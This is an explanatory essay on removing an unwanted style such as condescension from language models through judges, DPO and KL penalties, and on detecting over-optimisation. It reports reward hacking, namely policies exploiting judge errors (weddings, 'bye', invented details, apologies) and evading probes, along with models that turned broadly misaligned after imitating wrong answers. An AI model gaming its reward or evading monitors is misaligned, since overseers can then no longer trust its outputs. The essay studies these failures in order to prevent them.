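GRPO seems the better default for a judge that gives one score per answer, because it is simpler and needs less memory. PPO is more attractive when the developer can score parts of an answer separately. Wu and colleagues tested separate scoring by training GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the judge. They compared giving the model a single score at the end with giving it a score after each sentence, equal to the change in toxicity that sentence caused.

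| Model | Toxicity (0 to 1) | Perplexity (lower means more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One score per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One score per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Scoring each sentence worked better on both measures. The test may understate both trained models' toxicity, because the same classifier appears to have provided both the reward and the test scores. The texts were also at most 48 tokens long. For condescension, the judge would need training on partial answers to score them reliably.

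### Why style needs a second score

A judge of condescension is unlikely to mark down the reply "Your payslip shows your pay", which is polite but useless. Suppose the reference model gives such empty replies 1% of the time, with that 1% taken from the answer with three remarks. If the judge scores them at 0, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 gives them 15% of the time. The KL penalty can't prevent this, because the formula multiplies the probabilities of the empty reply and the clean explanation by the same factor. Refusals can become more common in the same way.

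Ziegler and colleagues did not need a second score because their task was simple. Their raters judged only the style of short passages of fiction, and the KL penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. An assistant's answer also has to be correct and complete, so the developer needs a separate score for usefulness.

Separate ratings also make the raters' work easier. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

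#### Weighted sums

The usual way to combine the scores is to add them:

total = usefulness + w × style score

The weight w sets how much extra usefulness makes up for a condescending remark. At w = 1, an answer with one such remark scores higher than a clean answer if its usefulness score is more than one point higher. Wu and colleagues combined three scores this way for question answering, and could change the model's behaviour by changing the weights. The right weights are hard to guess because each judge has its own scale.

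Dai and colleagues tried seven weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. With weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, the policy improved on one goal but got worse on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as their method, which sets a limit on harm.

Another option is to multiply the scores, as *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) does with legibility, relevance and correction of errors. An answer that scores 0 on any of these then gets no reward. This requires scores with a meaningful zero, which a judge trained only on rankings doesn't provide.

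#### A limit on harm

Safe RLHF maximises usefulness while keeping average harm below a limit. Its judge of harm, the *cost model*, learns from rankings and from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The labels train it to score unsafe answers above 0 and safe ones below. The training objective is still a weighted sum of usefulness and harm, but the algorithm raises the weight on harm when the policy's average cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is well below the limit.

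Dai and colleagues applied this method to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds with new data each time. They chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. According to human raters, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The final model's ratings imply that people would prefer it to the original in about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. From the second round on, the researchers also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers, so the improvement wasn't due to the limit alone.

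A weakness of the limit is that it applies to the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one very harmful answer with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which satisfies a limit of 0. A developer who cares most about the worst insults would also have to count violations.

For condescension, a limit seems better than a fixed weight, because "almost no condescending answers" is easier to justify than any particular trade-off between tone and usefulness. But a limit requires training the judge on some absolute labels as well as rankings. Harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with an ordinary safety classifier, so the rankings mattered too.

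#### A penalty from a probe

A developer who already has a general-purpose judge may only need to correct one of its habits. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did this with a *probe*, a very simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations. They trained it on about 400 examples to recognise sycophancy from the judge's activations, then subtracted its output from the judge's score:

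new score = judge's score − λ × sycophancy score

They set λ so that the penalty varied 75% as much as the judge's original score across different answers to the same prompt, which left the score with more influence than the penalty.

To test the method, researchers asked a chat model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem. A sycophantic model gives warmer feedback when the user likes the poem. Under best-of-n with the original judge, this gap in warmth grew as n rose to 32, but it shrank when the penalty was added. A second judge reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

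The experiment shows that a small labelled dataset can change what a judge rewards, but Papadatos and Freedman didn't train a policy, and they left the effect on feedback quality to future work. Some of the probe's training examples were also very close to the test. The researchers labelled glowing or scathing feedback on poems as sycophantic and neutral feedback as not sycophantic, so the probe may partly have learned to penalise strong opinions.

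In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used a probe to choose which of a small model's answers to train it toward. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%. When an ordinary text classifier chose the answers instead, the share fell to 11%, but the same classifier also measured the result. With one training run per method and 100 test prompts, the three-point difference between the methods could easily be chance.

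A policy might also learn to evade the probe while still writing in the harmful style. Wehner and Fritz found little sign of this, since their probe still separated toxic from harmless answers almost perfectly after training. But they also cite experiments in which models trained by reinforcement learning did learn to evade simple probes, so their result alone is not much reassurance.

Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, reduced this risk by reading activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy could influence the probe only through the text it wrote. Their system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the policy becoming more accurate. The rest came from a procedure that detected doubtful claims and prompted the policy to correct them. The result is better evidence about using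 probes as part of a larger system than about training a habit out of a model.

Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level. This penalty is useful when a developer is training for something else and wants to avoid making sycophancy worse. But if the reference model is already very sycophantic, its level is far too high a limit.

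### The reward with the wrong sign

A programming error can train a model to produce the very text it was meant to avoid. Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to write cheerful text when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

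Because the judge is trained to recognise the worst answers, reversing the sign of its score trains the policy to produce them. For the three payslip answers at β = 1, the formula for the optimum then gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.003. The probability of the clean answer falls from one in 20 to about one in 300, and the KL penalty keeps the insults well written.

Checking the judge on a sneering answer and its clean version wouldn't reveal this error, because the judge was working correctly. The developer has to run the same check on the final reward the policy receives, after all the weights, penalties and rescaling. Separate code should also record the judge's original score during training and stop the run if it falls. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any rater halt the training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop the assembly line.

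### The closest experiments

None of these experiments trained a judge only on bad answers and then used it to remove a harmful style. Ziegler and colleagues came closest on style. They collected 5,000 comparisons, where a rater picked the best of four continuations by the original model. They used these to train a judge, then trained a policy against it. People preferred the new policy's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vivid description. Collecting 20,000 comparisons or gathering new ones during training didn't help. But these were desirable styles, and some of the ranked continuations were probably good examples of them.

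Dai and colleagues came closest to training a judge of harm only on ranked bad answers. In 44% of their first-round pairs, both answers were unsafe, and the judge had to learn which was worse. In another 41%, both were safe, so the judge also learned from many acceptable answers. Wu and colleagues removed a harmful style, but they used a classifier trained on millions of human ratings of online text.

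A developer can test the judge with best-of-n sampling before starting reinforcement learning. For each of a few hundred prompts, people compare the highest-scoring of 64 answers with one picked at random, without knowing which is which. If they don't find the highest-scoring answers less condescending and at least as useful, training the policy against the same judge is unlikely to help.

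## Training directly on ranked pairs without a separate judge

Reinforcement learning against a judge takes two rounds of training, one for the judge and one for the policy. DPO, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), trains the policy on the preference pairs in a single round. Studies of DPO provide much of the evidence that a language model can learn to write better answers than any in its ranked data.

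### From the optimal policy to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, solved for the score:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel, and the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b becomes:

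P = σ(β log(π*(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π*(b|x) / π_ref(b|x)))

DPO replaces π* with the policy and minimises −log P over the preference pairs, where a is the preferred answer. This is the same loss that trains a judge, except that the scores come from the policy's own probabilities.

At the start, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and P is 50%. Suppose training makes the payslip answer with 2 condescending remarks 1.5 times as likely as before and the one with 3 remarks half as likely. The ratio of their probabilities has then tripled, and at β = 1, P rises to 75%. At β = 0.1, the ratio would have to grow by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, for P to reach 75%. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model, as it does in reinforcement learning.

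DPO is simpler because it works without training a judge, using a value model, or sampling new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it can represent any reward a judge could have learned, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect the best policy. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO did, and matched or beat existing methods at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

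This method leaves the developer without a separate judge to score new answers. The developer therefore can't test a judge on edited answers before the policy changes, or use one for best-of-n sampling. The developer also can't add a usefulness score later, so the raters have to take usefulness into account when they rank. The trained policy does provide a score, β log(π/π_ref), that can act as an implicit judge, but it is available only after training.

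DPO also lacks a natural stopping point. When raters always agree, training a judge with the same loss would only push its scores further apart, whereas DPO keeps changing what the policy writes.

### The bold-heading experiment

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether a model can learn from the difference between two answers when neither is better than what it already writes. Their simplest experiment treated the number of bold headings as the measure of quality. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model:

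1. They took general prompts and added a request to include bolded sections. The untrained model wrote 5.9 headings per answer.
2. They had the same model write answers with an exact number of headings, such as 2 or 3, and checked the counts automatically.
3. They trained copies of the model on 16,384 examples, some by imitation and some with DPO, and counted the headings in answers to new prompts.

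| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, with 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

If bold headings are the unwanted style, the run trained to favour answers with 2 headings over answers with 3 is a small test of learning from ranked bad answers. The policy ended up with 1.1 headings, fewer than either answer in the training pairs. Training it to imitate the 2-heading answers only brought it down to 2.9. T-REX had already outperformed its best training examples in video games, and here a language model did the same in reducing an unwanted style.

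The prompts asked for bolded sections throughout, so the training worked against a direct request. That makes the suppression more impressive, but it also suggests that a policy trained this hard against condescension might refuse to explain basic terms even when a user asks.

The policy overshot in the run that preferred 3 headings to 2. In one printed example, the count went from 5 to 89 because the policy put almost every word in bold, which made the answer nearly unreadable. The pairs showed that 3 was better than 2 but contained no information about where to stop. A count of condescending remarks can't fall below zero, but a policy can still overshoot, for instance by cutting explanations that raters had found slightly patronising.

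The control with 3 headings in both answers barely changed the count, so the effect came from the difference between the answers. Still, the experiment covered only one small model and a feature that a program can count. The researchers also tried several training settings and kept the best, so a typical run might have changed the count less. In one case, imitation went well past its examples, from 9 headings to 24.6, for reasons that aren't clear.

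### Weak pairs at a larger scale

Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on general ability, using Tülu 3, an openly documented family of chat models, as the comparison. Tülu 3's developers built preference pairs from strong models' answers, which GPT-4o scored, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues started from the same half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and used the same prompts, but they took every preferred answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, without a judge.

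| Model | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, source of the rejected answers | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, source of the preferred answers | 57.5 |
| 8B model before DPO | 57.2 |
| 8B model after DPO on the weak pairs | 63.4 |
| 8B model after DPO on the Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The weak pairs did as well as the expensive ones, and the trained model clearly outperformed the source of its preferred answers. In a related test, all the answers came from older and weaker models. Imitating the preferred answers lowered another 8-billion-parameter model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

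To find out how good the preferred answer has to be, the researchers built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models. The preferred answers only needed to be about as good as the policy's own. Better ones added little, and much worse ones gave smaller gains. The gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers mattered more. Performance improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off.

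Answers sampled from the policy meet this threshold automatically. Answers from a model that was asked to be extremely condescending may fall below it, so they are safer as rejected answers than as preferred ones.

A preferred answer can also be worse in some respects, and DPO teaches the model those flaws too. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was easier to trick into unsafe answers than the smaller one. After training on the pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. It fell to 79.1 with the Tülu 3 pairs instead, so the prompts probably account for part of the drop. Similarly, the least condescending payslip answer might also be the least accurate.

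### Why two poor answers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their result for logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs up the features of its input. Each classifier is an arrow of length 1, and its first coordinate measures how well it agrees with the truth. The other coordinates are mistakes. A small example with three classifiers shows the idea:

| Classifier | Arrow | Accuracy |
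|---|---|---|
| Student | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 80% |
| Better teacher | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 70% |
| Worse teacher | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 59% |

Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it along the difference between the teachers' arrows, which is (0.32, −0.16, 0). The first coordinate is positive because the better teacher is closer to the truth, even if both are bad. The subtraction also cancels most of the mistake they share. Adding the difference once raises the student's accuracy to 84%, and adding it five times raises it to 87%, even though both teachers were worse than the student was before this training. With much more training, the remaining mistake dominates and accuracy gradually falls toward 85%.

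The method fails when the leftover mistake reinforces one that the student already makes. If α stands for a classifier's first coordinate, the student improves as long as

(α_better − α_worse)(1 − α_student²) > α_student × overlap

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' mistakes lines up with the student's own. Random mistakes rarely line up when there are many dimensions. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers at 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

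Preference data about style isn't random, though. Habits that all the payslip answers share, such as a stiff opening sentence, cancel out, but length doesn't, because it falls along with the number of remarks. If the policy already tends to leave things out, training on these pairs will make that worse.

### Learning from answers that are all wrong

A year earlier, in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) had trained a model on pairs in which both answers were wrong. They chose tasks where some wrong answers are measurably closer to the truth than others. For example, if the shortest route through a network has length 5, a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. The other tasks were knowledge puzzles, commonsense questions and short biographies.

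First, they checked whether AI rankers could put wrong answers in order. Choosing at random would be right half the time.

| How GPT-4o ranked the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Compared two answers | 56.2% |
| Compared them in both orders, keeping only consistent verdicts | 62.4% |
| Scored each answer, keeping the half of pairs with the widest gaps | 64.1% |
| Scored each answer, keeping the tenth with the widest gaps | 70.9% |

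Even the best of these misranks nearly three pairs in ten. GPT-4o was also clearly worse at ranking its own answers than those of other models, which is a problem for a developer who wants a policy to rank its own answers by how condescending they are. Current models would probably do better on all of this.

Yao and colleagues then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 4,000 wrong-over-wrong pairs for each task. Training on the widest-gap pairs, drawn from three models' answers, raised its accuracy by 7.0 percentage points on average. Most of the gain came from two tasks. The model solved 30.3% of shortest-route problems, up from 14.2%, although every route in its training data was wrong. On knowledge puzzles and commonsense questions, the gain was only about one point. Each task had only around 60 test questions or fewer, so the individual figures are rough.

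More accurate labels did not guarantee more improvement. When Yao and colleagues labelled pairs with the true measure of wrongness, accuracy rose by only about 5 points on average. In many of those pairs, the two answers were close in wrongness, so a wide gap may matter more than a perfect label. For condescension, this suggests training first on pairs that differ by several condescending remarks, then adding closer pairs.

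On the three tasks that allow a comparison, training on pairs of one right and one wrong answer raised accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with about 6 points for the pairs of wrong answers with the widest gap between them. This is another reason to include clean payslip answers in the rankings.

### Where later experiments disagree

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, applied the same idea to models that write out their reasoning. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions over a 3-billion-parameter model's worked about as well as training it on verified solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Training the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made it worse.

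Lee and colleagues also found that the policy's maths score rose from about 71.1% to 71.9% when both solutions in each pair were wrong. It still rose when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. They conclude that the policy learns more from the quality of the reasoning than from the final answer. But these results also mean that a higher score after DPO doesn't prove that the policy learned the intended ranking. A developer can check by training a second copy on reversed labels, as Geng and colleagues did with the headings. If both copies become less condescending, something other than the ranking is responsible.

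Training on weak pairs sometimes makes a model worse. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), pairs from two search models with 7 and 3 billion parameters lowered a stronger model's score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge, its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When one model always supplied the preferred answer and another always supplied the rejected one, the score fell by 0.1 points on average. Several other small and medium-sized models showed a similar difference.

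Their explanation is that two fixed sources differ in habits as well as quality. If a share p₁ of the preferred source's answers has some feature and a share p₂ of the other source's does, the feature alone predicts the label with this accuracy:

½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 20%, a rule based only on bullet points picks the preferred answer 80% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because every batch has the same bias. Curci and colleagues found that, in one dataset, a simple classifier could separate preferred from rejected maths answers perfectly using only their formatting. Drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average result for three of the four models they trained.

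This conflicts with the good results Geng and colleagues got from fixed pairs. The two groups trained mostly different models and used different source models, so the conflict may be less direct than it looks. Curci and colleagues also note that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 found the two kinds of data complementary.

DPO learns differences in style so readily that it can miss differences in correctness. This finding is partly good news for a developer removing a style, because the difference in style is what the policy should learn. But DPO will also learn the other differences between the answers. If the developer asks one model for mild condescension and another for severe condescension, the policy will also learn the first model's formatting. Sampling both answers from the policy with the same prompt avoids this.

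### When both answers become less likely

Each DPO step pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, yet both can fall. The loss depends only on how their ratio has changed. Suppose the reference model usually gives a payslip answer with 2 or 3 condescending remarks, but gives a clean one 4% of the time and an open insult 1% of the time. A developer trains on the pair that prefers 2 remarks to 3, at β = 1, until P is 73%. All three policies below satisfy this equally well:

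| Answer | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 remarks | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 remarks | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Clean | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Open insult | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Policies B and C give the preferred answer a lower probability than it had before training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this *likelihood displacement* and shows that the lost probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse them less often.

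When both answers are bad, training succeeds only if both become less likely. The developer wants policy B, which requires the answer with 2 remarks to become rarer. The risk is that the pair does not determine which other answers become more likely instead. Two of the 21 datasets that Geng and colleagues tested made the policy worse. In those datasets, both answers in each pair came from much stronger models, and both became less likely during training. The researchers suspect that the policy learned to avoid good behaviour. Making two condescending answers less likely would at least push the policy away from bad behaviour, but it could still end up producing insults or nonsense.

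According to *Unintentional Unalignment*, displacement happens when the two answers in a pair are too similar. The paper introduces a score, based on the model's internal representation of the answers, to identify the pairs responsible, and filtering them out prevented the loss of refusals. This makes removing a style harder, because matched pairs are the best protection against confounds but contain very similar answers. A payslip answer and its copy with one sneer removed share nearly all their words, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's.

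A developer with mostly matched pairs should therefore probably train a judge, because its scores, unlike probabilities, don't have to sum to 1. With DPO, it helps to track the probability of some clean answers outside the training data. If the bad answers become less likely and the clean ones more likely, training is going well. If both become less likely, someone should read what the policy now writes.

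### Imitating bad answers and ranking them

Imitating bad answers can lower a model's quality and also make it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in models that learned to give harmless but false answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports. Earlier work had found it with openly harmful data, such as bad medical advice.

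The researchers had models write wrong answers and then rewrite them three times to make them more wrong. They sorted the results into five levels, from nearly right to absurd, and fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on each. They then asked questions unrelated to the training and used automated graders to look for *misaligned* answers, meaning harmful or untrustworthy ones. With maths training data, the misaligned share was 4% after training on the mildest errors and over 60% after training on the worst. The model's general abilities barely declined.

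Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the cause is a conflict between what the model states and what it believes. After training, it gave wrong answers to open-ended questions but still favoured the right ones in multiple-choice questions. In a second experiment, they taught models false versions of 12 recent news events, using two kinds of training data. For 11 of the 12 events, data that described a world in which the false version was true led to less misalignment than data from a model simply told to assert it. Standard safety filters flagged almost none of the data of either kind.

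These models imitated wrong answers, and imitation makes a wrong answer more likely whatever the alternative. Ranking teaches the policy how one wrong answer differs from another, which made it right more often in Yao and colleagues' experiments. But every DPO step still includes a push toward the preferred answer, and *Knowingly Wrong* did not test DPO. Yao and colleagues measured accuracy, not misalignment, so ranking bad answers could still have a milder form of the same side effect. Condescension may also differ from falsehood, since an answer can be patronising without contradicting anything the model represents as true.

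A common first step in DPO is to fine-tune the policy on the preferred answers. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this when the pairs come from a different model, so that the reference model resembles the source of the data. It would be a mistake here, because if all the answers are condescending, it trains the policy to imitate the condescension. Sampling the answers from the policy itself makes this step unnecessary.

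## Stopping over-optimisation and renewing the judge

If a policy trains against a judge for long enough, it usually over-optimises, meaning that the judge's score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. A developer who wants to remove condescension has to notice when this starts, then either stop training or continue with a judge retrained on newer answers.

### Why optimisation finds the judge's mistakes

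Every judge overrates some answers and underrates others. Optimisation favours answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it. The winning answers are therefore overrated on average, even if the judge's errors are random.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They give a formula for the simplest case. If true quality and the judge's error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the real share of any gain in score is:

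Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Suppose the quality of the policy's payslip answers has a variance of 1 and the judge's errors have a variance of 0.25. Then 80% of a gain in score reflects a gain in quality. Late in training, when nearly every answer is clean, the variance in quality might be only 0.05. If the errors still have a variance of 0.25, only 17% of any further gain in score reflects a gain in quality.

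Quality still rises in this simple case, but more slowly than the score. It can fall if the judge's errors grow as the policy changes. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a high score usually goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation pushes the policy toward kinds of answers that were rare in the judge's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features. A judge trained only on bad answers has this problem sooner than most, because its training data contained none of the clean answers it should reward.

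The policy can change suddenly as the KL penalty is lowered. Suppose the reference model answers the payslip question with a string of apologies and no explanation once in 10,000 times. The judge's training data included no such reply, and the judge wrongly scores it 5, while the answers with 3, 2 and 0 condescending remarks still score −3, −2 and 0. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the optimal policy gives the apologies 11% of the time. With β = 0.5, it gives them more than 97% of the time. A developer who halves the penalty to remove the last few condescending remarks could end up with a policy that almost always apologises and explains nothing.

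### Weddings, goodbyes and invented facts

The best-known case comes from OpenAI, where a team led by Paul Christiano accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a judge of positive sentiment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the story from a 2022 blog post. Every continuation the model wrote ended up at a wedding party, though the bloggers had tried only openings from fiction. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the current story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

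Christiano's explanation is that the judge was a weak predictor of sentiment and probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding scored highest however the story began. The judge correctly scored weddings as happy, but its score didn't reward staying with the original story. A judge of condescension could similarly drive a policy toward one polite reply that fits every question.

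Policies also exploit more superficial features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists length, formatting, emojis and particular short phrases. A judge of condescension could easily overrate apologies, which may be more common in the better-ranked answers because people seldom apologise while sneering.

In a milder case, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a judge to predict which messages would get a "love" reaction from users, then optimised a chatbot against it. Users tended to give this reaction at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive it. The share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% under moderate optimisation and 2.8% under strong optimisation. The chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and in some conversations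 the most strongly optimised version said "bye" at every turn. Averages could easily hide a change this small, so somebody has to read the answers.

The ranking data alone doesn't determine which mistakes the policy will find. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained two judges, one from a Qwen model and one from a Llama model, on preference pairs from the same collection and matched their accuracy. They optimised small policies against each judge, then asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, and also asked ordinary factual questions.

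| Policy | Invented details about non-existent things | Left ordinary questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before optimisation | 83% | 10% |
| Llama, before optimisation | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen, trained against the Qwen judge | 97% | 10% |
| Llama, trained against the Qwen judge | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained against the Llama judge | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, trained against the Llama judge | 30% | 98% |

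Neither judge could check facts. The Qwen judge gave high scores to confident details, and the Llama judge to signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look up the answer. But both judges scored answers that went along with a user's wrong suggestion about the same as answers that didn't, and the policies' tendency to go along hardly changed. A judge that scores flattering and unflattering answers alike will probably leave the amount of flattery unchanged.

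### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring over-optimisation precisely would take a huge number of human labels. Gao and colleagues avoided this by letting a large judge, with 6 billion parameters, stand in for people:

1. The large judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a policy.
2. The researchers trained smaller judges on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
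3. They optimised a policy against each small judge, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the large judge's score as the measure of true quality.

True quality first rose and then fell. The curves had a different shape for each method:

gain with best-of-n = d(α − βd)

gain with reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The constants α and β come from fitting the curves to the data, so this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly the judge's errors then reduce it.

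Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where it is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. At d = 4, it is 4 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the answers are no better than before. The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which shows roughly how many answers these distances correspond to:

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
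| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

With these constants, best-of-n achieves at least about 90% of the possible gain with anywhere from 16 to 1,000 answers, and 24 million is far more than anyone will draw. Reinforcement learning can optimise much further because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. It also needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so the two methods need different KL limits.

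Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger judges allowed more optimisation before quality fell. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, judges of every size did little better than chance. In one test, quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's.

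The constants for a judge of condescension could be much worse than these, because Gao and colleagues' judges didn't have to extrapolate from uniformly bad answers. The large and small judges may also share errors that people would notice. The experiment treats the labels as correct by definition, so it leaves out cases where raters prefer the wrong answer.

DPO follows a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

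In more recent experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, quality levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty. They measured quality by the average score of two much stronger judges. After 600 training steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the training judge's score was not matched in the stronger judges' scores, but quality had dropped by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. More preference pairs reduced this unmatched share. When the judge picked the best of 64 answers, the share fell from 42% with 5,000 pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

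### Noticing it during training

A developer needs a second measurement to detect over-optimisation, because the judge's own score does not show it. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, that score kept growing roughly in proportion to d even as true quality fell.

Bai and colleagues split the preference data for their helpful and harmless assistant in half and trained a judge on each half. They optimised policies against one judge and scored the answers with both. The two scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the judge used for training gave higher scores than the other, which is a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that judge. The gap appeared later with larger judges.

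This check needs no extra labels, although each judge learns from only half the data. Its weakness, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, is that the judges may make the same mistakes. If condescending answers are longer throughout the payslip data, both judges may learn to reward brevity, and their scores would then agree while the policy's answers shrank to a sentence. A second judge built on a different model would probably be more independent, since the Qwen and Llama judges rewarded such different things after learning from the same collection of pairs.

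People can catch the errors that two judges share. Developers save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the policy at different stages of training, and raters compare the checkpoints' answers to the same prompts without knowing which checkpoint wrote which answer. Bai and colleagues did this with crowdworkers. Their policies improved considerably during training, but the crowdworkers' preferences didn't match those the judge's scores predicted.

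The Bradley–Terry formula helps to estimate how much of a gain in the judge's score is real. Suppose the judge scores a later checkpoint's payslip answers 1.5 points above an earlier one's. People should prefer the later answers about 82% of the time. If they prefer them only 60% of the time, the real difference is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points, roughly a quarter of the judge's figure. With 400 comparisons, the measured preference has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human label, checking ten checkpoints this way would cost at least $4,000.

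### Penalties, ensembles and adaptive judges

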